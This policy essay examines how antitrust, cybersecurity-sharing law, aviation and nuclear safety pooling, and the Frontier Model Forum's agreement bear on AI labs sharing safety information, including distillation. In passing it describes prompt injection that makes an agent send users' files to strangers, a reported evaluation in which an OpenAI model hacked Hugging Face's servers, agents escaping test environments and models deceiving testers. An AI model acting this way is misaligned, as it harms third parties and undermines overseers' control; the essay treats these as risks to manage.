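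The Act also protects companies from lawsuits outside antitrust. Courts must promptly dismiss a suit against a private company for sharing or receiving indicators or defensive measures if the company followed the Act's rules. A company that shares electronically with the federal government generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel to get this protection. Sharing is voluntary, and the Act imposes no liability on a company that chooses not to share.

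Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, or use software that does so. For instance, if attackers broke into a lab through a customer's account, the lab could describe what they did with the account but would usually have to remove the customer's name.

Governments must not release information that companies share with them under the Act in response to public-records requests. Regulators also may not use this information to take action against a company's lawful activities, although it can inform cybersecurity rules. These provisions matter only when a company shares information with a government, since public-records laws do not cover messages between two private firms.

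The Act's trade-secret provisions also protect a company more when it shares information with the government than when it shares with a rival. A company does not lose trade-secret protection by giving information to the federal government, and it can designate the information as proprietary. The Act has no equivalent guarantee for information shared with a competitor, but it does require the recipient to obey any lawful restrictions the sender places on using the information or passing it on. A lab that wants to keep a detection method secret should therefore attach such restrictions.

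The Act also leaves existing contracts and trade-secret rights in place, so its liability protection may not cover a lab that shares a supplier's confidential technique.

### Which AI safety information fits

The Act clearly covers attacks on a lab's servers. If hackers try to steal a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, the lab may tell its rivals which addresses the attack came from, which software flaw the hackers used and how to fix it. The Act probably also covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent reading it will, for example, send the user's files to a stranger. Such an attack targets the confidentiality of the user's data, which the Act plainly covers.

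It is less clear whether the Act covers jailbreaks. A prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus defeats a safeguard, so it seems like a threat indicator. But the Act is about protecting computer systems and the information on them, and this prompt may leave the lab's system intact while endangering people elsewhere. A lab could argue that the prompt compromises the integrity of the model, but it could not be sure that a court would agree.

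Distillation raises a similar doubt. Someone who uses stolen passwords to copy a model's abilities fits the Act's definition of a threat fairly well, but a paying customer who collects outputs in breach of contract may not. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share intelligence about attacks. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what companies need for AI, but that the Act would benefit from definitions related to distillation attacks. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by people who helped develop the AI bill, takes the stricter view that the Act does not cover the current AI risks. Daniel's view seems closer to the Act's text on break-ins and theft.

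The law almost certainly doesn't cover a training method that makes a model less likely to deceive its users, because such deception isn't an unauthorised effort against a computer system. The same goes for the results of tests of a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

The Act may cover only some of what labs want to know about an incident. Just Security recounts that in 2026, during an evaluation, an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Information about how the model got in would count as a threat indicator, because the definition doesn't require a human attacker. But other labs would also want to know why the model did it and what change in training would stop it from doing so again. A lawyer might argue that retraining the model is a defensive measure against further break-ins, but few labs would want to be the first to test that argument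 in court. Labs could still share the explanation under ordinary antitrust law, but they would face the uncertainty that the Act removed for conventional attacks.

### Whether companies shared more

Most of the evidence comes from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system that the Department of Homeland Security started in 2016. It passes indicators and defensive measures between government and private participants in a form that their computers can use directly. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures:

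| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation grew for four years, then fell from 252 non-federal participants in 2020 to 87 in 2024. The inspector general criticised the programme for doing too little to recruit new participants.

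The volume figures depend heavily on a few contributors. The collapse in 2022 came after a federal participant that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped sharing. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one private cybersecurity platform, which supplied 89 per cent of the collection open to all participants. The inspector general also asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied, all of them private organisations. Those interviewed found the system useful. This is weak evidence, because participants who had lost interest were probably the least likely to reply.

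Users have also complained about the information's quality since the programme's best years. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* (2024) describes a review of 2019 and 2020 that found the information was not always good enough to identify and counter threats. In the joint review of 2023 and 2024, the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General and the inspectors general of six departments concluded that sharing had improved overall, but agencies still reported problems. The Commerce Department said many indicators lacked the context needed to judge whether they were still relevant. A Treasury team received some warnings weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The Energy Department reported that companies were growing tired of the number of indicators.

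An exchange of AI incident reports could easily have the same problem. If lawyers remove every detail that might reveal a lab's plans, the engineers who receive a report may have nothing to act on.

Some of the feared harms have not appeared. Officials at the six departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said that activities under the Act had not harmed Americans' privacy or civil liberties. Senior prosecutors generally could not recall using information shared under the Act as evidence.

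None of this measures the effect of the antitrust exemption very well. The counts cover traffic through a government system, but the exemption matters most when companies talk to each other directly, which the inspectors general did not count. They did find that concerns persisted after the Act passed, with the Justice Department reporting that some companies still believed sharing threat information could cause legal and competitive problems, including antitrust ones. Just Security's article argues that the Act greatly improved clarity even if it barely changed what was lawful. That seems right for the text of the law, but it evidently did not reassure everyone, perhaps because some companies had other reasons not to share.

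### Expiry and temporary renewals

Congress set the main provisions to expire after about ten years, at the end of September 2025. They have since lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The February renewal ran to the end of September 2026. Before that deadline, Congress extended the provisions to 11 December 2026 in a temporary funding bill (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the Act is in force, but it will lapse after 11 December unless Congress extends it again.

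When the Act lapses, companies may go on sharing, but its protections cover only what they shared before the lapse. These lapses are a rough test of how much the protections matter. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. A company with an established routine can continue through a six-week gap, especially if it expects Congress to restore the law, but a company deciding whether to build a sharing programme has to think about the next ten years. AI labs are closer to the position of a company deciding whether to start.

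Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will not support a long-term renewal without a provision to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, so the delay has little to do with antitrust. The Trump administration wants a straightforward extension, as do 35 business groups that wrote to congressional leaders in November to ask for ten more years (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The groups argued that defenders need to share information faster because AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly, and that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty. The House included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's version has none. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a broader House bill on frontier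 AI would also renew the Act.

Renewal alone would not settle the doubts about jailbreaks and distillation. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that experts were concerned that uncertainty over liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools. According to Bureaucracy Times, the office added that the Act predates generative AI, which makes AI-specific threats hard to report. Daniel would renew the current text for a medium term to give lawmakers time to add the kinds of AI information that companies will need to share.

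## Airlines and nuclear plants: safety reports pooled through a neutral body

US airlines and nuclear plant operators each share much of their safety information through a neutral body, which collects it from the whole industry, studies it and passes on the lessons. The airlines' body receives reports with the names removed, while the nuclear operators' body knows which plant it is criticising but keeps the criticism private. The cybersecurity law of 2015, by contrast, mainly helps companies warn one another directly.

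### How airlines pool their data

Airlines gather two main kinds of safety information. Pilots and other staff report their own mistakes and close calls through Aviation Safety Action Programs, which largely shield them from punishment. Aircraft can also record hundreds of measurements during each flight, such as altitude and throttle settings. In a flight-data programme, an airline's computers search the recordings of ordinary flights for anything outside set limits, such as too fast a descent. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by Congress's audit office, explained that the recordings show what happened and the crew reports are more likely to show why.

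One airline described in the report found that its planes descended too fast unusually often at one runway. It concluded that air traffic control had set the approach too high and told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. The approach was then changed. But an airline that looks only at its own flights may see too few cases to notice such a pattern.

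In October 2007 the FAA and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) to combine the data. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) describes how it worked:

1. Each airline removes details that identify the crew and the company.
2. It sends the data to MITRE, a non-profit corporation that runs research centres for the government. A signed agreement sets out how MITRE may store, use and pass on the data.
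3. MITRE combines the data with other sources, such as government accident records.
4. A board approves every study. Its members come from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labour unions.
5. The board sends the findings to joint government and industry teams, which decide whether anyone should act. For airlines this is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST).

Since 2010, airlines have also been able to compare their own safety records with an average across airlines, according to ASIAS. An airline can learn that its pilots get more ground-proximity warnings than average without learning which rivals get fewer.

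One early study began with reports of false or overcautious ground-proximity warnings in Northern California. The analysts used what they learned to find other places with frequent warnings, and CAST adopted three safety measures as a result.

ASIAS says seven airlines signed up in 2007, while the inspector general counts 11 original members. By 2013 it had 44 members, which flew 95 per cent of US airline operations. It then had access to more than 136,000 crew reports and to recordings from over nine million flights, although the recordings covered only about 41 per cent of operations. More than 220 operators now take part, including helicopter and private aircraft operators.

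Airlines had a commercial reason to collect flight data. In 1997 the FAA made a preliminary estimate that a programme for 50 aircraft would cost about $760,000 a year and save $1.65 million, mostly on engine maintenance and fuel.

### Which fears the aviation rules answer

In 1997 only four US airlines had flight-data programmes, compared with about 33 foreign airlines. GAO found that the main obstacle was managers' and pilots' fear that the FAA would use the data to punish them, that journalists would obtain it through public-records requests, and that plaintiffs would demand it in lawsuits.

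In its rule *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the FAA addressed the first fear by promising not to use data from approved flight-data programmes in enforcement actions against an airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. FAA inspectors also could not use the confidential ASIAS data to oversee airlines. This protection has a drawback, since 74 per cent of the inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS said in the inspector general's survey that seeing national trends would improve their oversight.

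A 1996 statute, the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, bars the FAA from disclosing voluntarily submitted safety information if it finds that disclosure would discourage people from submitting it and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's duties. A 2012 provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 49* covers crew reports, flight data and ASIAS studies, but lets the FAA release information that no longer identifies anyone. In 2024 Congress extended both protections to others who receive the information from the FAA.

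The agency has since proposed similar protection for the US Aviation Safety Team, which grew out of the ASIAS board. FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) argues that companies would be reluctant to share unverified reports that might become public. The protection would not cover reports of possible crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct.

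These measures protect airlines much less in lawsuits. The statutes restrict the FAA and those who receive information from it, so they do not clearly stop a court from ordering an airline to hand over its own copy. In 1997 airlines were asking judges for protection case by case.

Airlines protect their secrets mainly through the agreement with MITRE and by removing names. NBAA, a trade association for business aviation, says MITRE's position as a trusted third party reassures operators who worry about privacy.

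None of these rules exempts airlines from antitrust law, but the programme's design keeps the antitrust risk fairly low. Crew reports and flight recordings are about how planes fly, so they would not help an airline predict a rival's fares. The benchmarks do not show any one company's results. The risk might be higher if airlines pooled their plans for buying safety equipment.

### The nuclear operators' institute

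In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, had at first made the same mistake when a valve stuck open, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

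The companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, though no law required them to. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the companies oversee the institute but also gave it ample authority to press any of them to change. They recognised that one company's actions affected them all, since an accident at a badly run plant could turn the public against every reactor in the country.

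INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect each plant against standards that the industry helped to write, and gives the plant an unpublished score from one (best) to five. It also sends all its members accounts of incidents, with recommendations. Later inspections check whether plants have followed these recommendations, a power that ASIAS does not have over airlines.

Much of the pressure comes from chief executives. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that the executives met several times a year and had to attend a meeting about the plant evaluations. The chairman of American Electric Power said he always knew what was going on at the company's two reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

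Insurance adds to the pressure. After a large nuclear accident, federal law makes all reactor operators contribute to the compensation, so each partly insures the others. Devanney, a blogger and scathing critic of the nuclear regulator, writes that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure.

INPO keeps its evaluations secret mostly to address the fear of publicity. The regulator can see them, and GAO (1991) examined how the regulator used them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could withhold reports that INPO had supplied voluntarily. The drawback is that people who live near a plant cannot find out how it scored.

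The arrangement does less to ease other legal fears. The commission can still punish a plant for breaking its rules, and membership gives no immunity from lawsuits. Antitrust was a smaller problem than it would be for AI labs, because most electric utilities in 1979 were regulated monopolies in their own areas. They competed for few customers, so an operator could explain an embarrassing failure to other operators with little commercial risk.

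### The evidence that pooling improved safety

The 83 per cent fall in the risk of death in US commercial aviation, which supporters of pooling often cite, is better evidence for joint investigation of accidents than for pooling reports of near misses. The Flight Safety Foundation dates the fall to 1998–2008 and credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). CAST had worked mainly by studying past accidents, according to NHTSA (2016), the US road-safety agency. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which pools safety reports, started only in October 2007, so it can have contributed very little to the fall.

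CAST's contribution is hard to prove because aircraft, training and air traffic control were changing over the same years. The effect of ASIAS is even harder to isolate. Fatal accidents had become so rare that a few more or fewer could hide any effect, and almost every large airline had joined, leaving no comparison group.

Individual cases are more convincing. At Denver, planes approaching parallel runways kept setting off collision alarms. A government and industry team used pooled data from ASIAS to assess the risk, which led in 2022 to a new approach path for one runway, angled three degrees away from the other. Nobody can say how many accidents this change prevented.

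INPO's contribution to nuclear safety is also very hard to isolate, because every operator belongs to it and all of them have the same regulator. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade body, NEI, describes 20 years of improvement in worker safety, public safety and reliability. It credits INPO, but also the plant operators, a strong regulator and that regulator's greater focus on the most serious risks.

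A collision over Washington in 2025 showed that an industry can collect a lot of data and still miss a danger. On 29 January, an Army helicopter hit a regional jet near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, told Congress that an ASIAS review had found 85 pilot reports of close calls between helicopters and planes near the airport, filed between February 2020 and October 2024 (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

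Automatic tracking showed many more encounters. Helicopters and planes came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month. ASIAS had access to this tracking data but did not actively monitor it. The airline that operated the jet belonged to ASIAS but could not see the data, and the Army did not participate. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

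NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the absence of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor. But the board put more of the blame on the FAA, which had placed the helicopter route close to a runway approach and failed to act on warnings. After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the airport had proposed moving or removing that part of the route. The board now wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. That seems sensible, because measurements can often be public while the reports in which people admit mistakes stay confidential.

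### How well the design would suit AI

Removing names works much less well when only a handful of companies report. Suppose three labs each tell an intermediary how often their AI agents broke out of a test environment last quarter, and the intermediary returns only the average. If Lab A reported 4 and the average is 10, Lab A knows that the other two reported 26 between them. If either of them then publishes its figure, Lab A can work out the other's. Written accounts are even harder to disguise, because engineers may recognise a rival's model from what it did. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own intermediary, faces the same problem.

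Labs also have more to lose than airlines if an anonymized report is traced back to them. An airline can describe a bad landing without revealing anything that helps a rival sell tickets. A lab that explains why its model deceived testers may have to describe how it trained the model, which is often what it most wants to keep from competitors.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that much AI incident data should be less sensitive than data about cyberattacks, and that anonymising and combining it is "an eminently solvable engineering problem". It suggests that insurers could run the pool. The argument is persuasive for the thousands of businesses that use AI, since one bank's report of a faulty customer-service agent looks much like another's, but less so for the few labs that train the most capable models.

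Those labs might do better to copy INPO and let a trusted body see the names. But INPO relies partly on inspectors from other plants, and few labs would welcome a competitor's engineers. An AI institute would probably need its own permanent inspectors, and would have to pay them enough to keep them from leaving for a lab.

AI also lacks settled categories of incident. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) notes that aviation accidents happen in a well-defined setting, while people can use AI almost anywhere. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes an early attempt to categorize incidents, in which researchers sorted reports into three groups (specification, robustness and assurance), with more than 100 examples of each. Roughly, these cover systems with the wrong goal, systems that fail in unusual conditions, and systems that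 people cannot adequately monitor or control. An engineer would not learn much about what to fix from such broad groups.

I would not treat this as a reason to wait, though.

Airlines also sorted their reports inconsistently, so MITRE translated them into common categories after receiving them. An AI intermediary could start the same way.

The lack of a strong regulator may be harder to overcome. The FAA's promise not to punish airlines mattered because the FAA could otherwise have punished them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, explains that AI developers face weaker reporting rules. California officials said that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing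 of lessons among developers.

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* argues that no developer wants to be the first to report its failures, because it cannot trust competitors to do the same. It proposes anonymous reports to a trusted third party until regulators can require reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to an older aviation scheme in which NASA collects confidential reports on the FAA's behalf, so that people do not have to report directly to the agency that could punish them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that reporting could bring the AI industry's safety culture closer to aviation's.

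GovAI would also give regulators more power. It recommends mandatory reports of near misses, independent investigations of serious incidents, rules on the data that labs must preserve, and trials of safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. It also wants regulators to check that developers fix the failures. The Washington collision suggests that this is at least as important as collecting the reports.

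Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that it would be modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on a standards body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

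FINRA and INPO both have ways to make companies join that the AI labs' proposed standards body would lack. Federal law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, and nuclear plants need insurance, which gives insurers a way to press them to join INPO. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the labs' plan (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Insurers could press a lab that stayed out to join, but probably only if lawmakers or large customers required labs to carry insurance.

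## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

AI labs already have their own intermediary, the Frontier Model Forum, though the companies that use it also fund it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit in July 2023 to work on the safety and security of the most advanced models, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information about certain dangers from frontier AI. They had no antitrust exemption written for AI, so their experience is some of the best evidence of how much labs will share under ordinary law.

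### Who belongs

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing them. It also needs a safety review process that can delay or suspend a release, and must commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

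Several important developers do not belong to the Forum. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is not a member, though Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* lists it as a defendant alongside three members, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in the lawsuit over an alleged slowdown pact. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not members either. The membership criteria do not mention nationality, so a non-member may have failed to meet them or may never have applied.

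These gaps limit what the agreement can achieve, because an attacker the members block can move to another company's model. They may also weaken the members' legal position, since an outsider could complain that its largest rivals were sharing an advantage among themselves. In its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Doing so would help with both problems.

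The Forum is registered under the part of US tax law that covers business associations, and it has a policy against lobbying. Information exchanges between firms are still subject to section 1 of the Sherman Act when they go through the Forum.

### What the agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum had a mandate to set up channels for sharing from its founding, but its members took another twenty months to sign the agreement. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could share and to establish "necessary legal protections". Meanwhile, the Forum briefed researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on threats. Briefings on published work carry little risk under antitrust or trade-secret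 law.

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

| Category | The Forum's examples | Likely commercial value to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to mislead a model, corrupted training data | Usually low |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack | Usually low |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks, and the ability to act autonomously | Potentially high if the model is unreleased |

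Capabilities of concern are the most awkward category for antitrust lawyers. Suppose a lab finds that its next model can plan and carry out a cyberattack without human help. If other labs knew that such abilities were close, they could test for them sooner. But they would also learn how good a rival's unreleased model is, and perhaps roughly when to expect it. The lab could reduce this problem by sharing the test but not the score, although the others would take the test less seriously without the score.

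The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers only part of what the Forum's members share under the agreement, mainly information about attacks on their servers. The ordinary legal rules apply to the rest.

The agreement also limits how members may use the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May, lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. A member may, for instance, use a rival's warning to build a test, improve its monitoring, or generate training data that closes a known safety gap. Like the terms of a non-disclosure agreement, this restriction helps under both trade-secret and antitrust law. It is difficult to enforce, however, because an engineer who has learned why a rival's safeguard failed cannot forget it when working on products.

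The full text of the agreement is not public. The Frontier Model Forum's page *FMF Information Sharing* sets out the three categories and links to announcements, but not to the agreement. Sharing is voluntary and confidential, and the Forum has built legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Outsiders do not know who inside each company may read a report, how quickly a member should send one, whether a member can withhold one from a particular rival, or what happens to a member that misuses what it learns.

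The agreement is voluntary, which matters more than any of these details. A member that discovers an embarrassing flaw apparently has no duty to tell the others, and could keep receiving their warnings without sending any. The Forum acknowledges that sharing depends heavily on trust and soon loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or commercial harm.

### What the members have shared

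In its February update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The protocols are the most encouraging item because they suggest that members share remedies as well as problems. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or cybersecurity that a researcher or an attacker might ask. In May, the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms.

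Outsiders cannot check these claims. The two documents do not give the number of reports, identify a flaw that a member fixed because of a warning, or say whether all six companies contribute. Some of this secrecy is justified, since anyone who learns of a working jailbreak could use it. But the Forum could publish the total number of warnings each year and the typical time a member took to act on one without helping an attacker or exposing any one company. The government's exchange for cyber threats had an inspector general who could count the reports shared and see when sharing collapsed, whereas only the Forum's members and staff would know if the same happened there.

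### Sharing is different from reporting

The May brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of warnings and lessons. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority, usually required by law, after an event that meets a set threshold. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at the US standards agency NIST, the Frontier Model Forum said that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

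The Forum thinks voluntary channels are generally better than mandatory reporting for near misses, such as when an AI agent escapes from its test environment but engineers stop it before it does any harm. This is because broad reporting duties could overwhelm regulators with minor cases and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The Forum also advises against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. GovAI, by contrast, wants near-miss reporting to be mandatory.

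The Forum's concern about discouraging candour is reasonable, and the history of airline safety data supports it. But its members are the companies that would have to file the reports, and a regulator learns nothing from a near miss that six labs discuss in confidence. A lab could discuss near misses with other labs and also report them to a regulator, since the Forum's distinction doesn't prevent a regulator from collecting near misses under a promise not to punish them.

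### Distillation as a test

Distillation is a useful test of the agreement because the labs have a strong commercial reason to cooperate against it. A company that trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model avoids much of the cost of developing the same abilities.

Distillation is also a safety problem. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, his written evidence to Congress as the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026) explained that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases its model openly, anyone can use those abilities for an attack. He acknowledged that distillation has many legitimate uses, and limited his concern to industrial-scale copying that breaches a developer's terms.

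One lab may see only part of such an operation, because the copier can spread its questions over many accounts at several labs so that its traffic at each looks fairly ordinary. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

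Ten days later, a journalist asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about this cooperation. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he declined to comment on it specifically but said the division monitored such matters in AI. He was open to "creative solutions" as long as the division could still crack down on unlawful collaboration. That answer would have given a lab's lawyers little to rely on.

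*House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) provides a transcript of the 4 June hearing at which Meserole testified. Meserole told Representative Vince Fong that the Forum had needed "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that it had not discussed how to counter distillation at all. He later told the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, that the current guidance left it unclear what companies could do.

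This is compatible with Bloomberg's report, since the three labs could have been exchanging some signs of distillation while their lawyers limited what they could discuss. But the headline about rivals uniting suggested a more vigorous effort than Meserole described two months later.

Meserole also said that the lead of American models over foreign ones had shrunk from perhaps 12 to 18 months to about four to six months, and that he thought the growth of distillation had something to do with it. He may be right, but the timing alone does not show how much of the change distillation caused, because foreign labs have also improved their own research.

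### Why a joint response is harder than a joint diagnosis

Suppose Lab A notices thousands of accounts sending slightly different versions of the same questions and describes the pattern to Labs B and C, which search their own records for it. The labs have shared a technical fact without committing to any action. If they leave out prices, sales and the names of honest customers, the exchange looks much like the sharing of threat signatures that the antitrust agencies approved of in 2014.

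Suppose the three labs agree to cut off the company behind the accounts. This is a group boycott, an agreement between competitors not to deal with someone. The target is also a competitor, and it would lose access to several leading models at once. American courts hold some boycotts illegal per se, particularly when the participating firms have market power or control something the target needs to compete. They judge others under the rule of reason.

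The target's copying might not excuse the labs. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had jointly refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against the designers and said that their boycott would not have been justified even if the copying had been unlawful. The labs would have a somewhat stronger defense, because they could point to breaches of contract and to the danger of powerful models without safeguards, but I would still expect a careful lawyer to raise the case early.

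A boycott can also hurt customers who have done nothing wrong. A university that runs a large evaluation, or a start-up that generates test data, may look a lot like a distiller. If one lab bans it by mistake, it can switch to another, but not if all the labs act on the same list. The labs then also have less reason to correct the mistake, because no rival will win the customer.

Other joint responses have similar problems. The labs might agree to limit how many questions a customer can ask, or to hide more of a model's reasoning so that its answers are less useful as training data. Either would make the product worse for honest customers. A lab that took either step alone would risk losing business to a rival that did not. That risk is why labs might prefer to act together, and also why their agreement would raise antitrust concerns.

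Diagnosis and response can be hard to separate. If Labs B and C ban the accounts a day after Lab A's warning, a plaintiff may allege that everyone understood what the warning was for. The labs could reduce this risk by sharing technical signs instead of blacklists, deciding independently, and recording their reasons.

Labs could also do a good deal more than exchange signs of copying without organising a boycott. For example, they could jointly study ways of making outputs less useful to a copier and leave each company free to decide whether to use them. That is closer to joint research, which US law treats more favourably than boycotts. Avoiding all discussion of countermeasures therefore seems more cautious than the law requires.

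Section 1 applies only to joint conduct, so a company can do more by acting alone. At the same hearing, Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, said that in January Google had disrupted IPIDEA, a network that let users disguise where their traffic came from. She said more than 500 threat actors had used it, for purposes including distillation.

Even good cooperation between labs would miss some copying. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but that copiers can also buy other people's conversations with a model from third parties. In that case, the lab may see only ordinary customer use in its records.

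### Is antitrust law the main obstacle?

Meserole's testimony is the most direct evidence that antitrust concerns restrict safety cooperation, and the case of distillation makes it more believable. The labs would gain commercially if they stopped others from copying their models, so a wish to keep secrets does not explain very well why they hold back from cooperating. The law is also unclear. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that withdrawing the old guidelines on collaboration had left industry without guidance.

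A lawyer can also be sincere and still be too cautious. If a lab shares a warning and customers sue for treble damages, people will ask who approved sharing it. But if the lawyer blocks the warning and another lab later suffers an attack that the warning might have prevented, probably nobody will connect the two.

But the same law has not stopped the members from exchanging jailbreaks, or Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from planning the standards body that The Information described. Setting standards for members could restrict competition more than a private warning does. Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs can already do more safety work together than the debate over a waiver suggests. This is informed opinion, but it does not protect a lab that relies on it.

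Some critics go further and doubt the labs' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. The administration took a similar view, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The moat is presumably a barrier that keeps smaller competitors out.

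These critics objected to an exemption that would let companies agree to limit or slow AI development. Meserole asked only for clear guidance on what security information companies may share. The critics may be right to oppose the exemption and still be wrong that antitrust concerns about sharing are invented.

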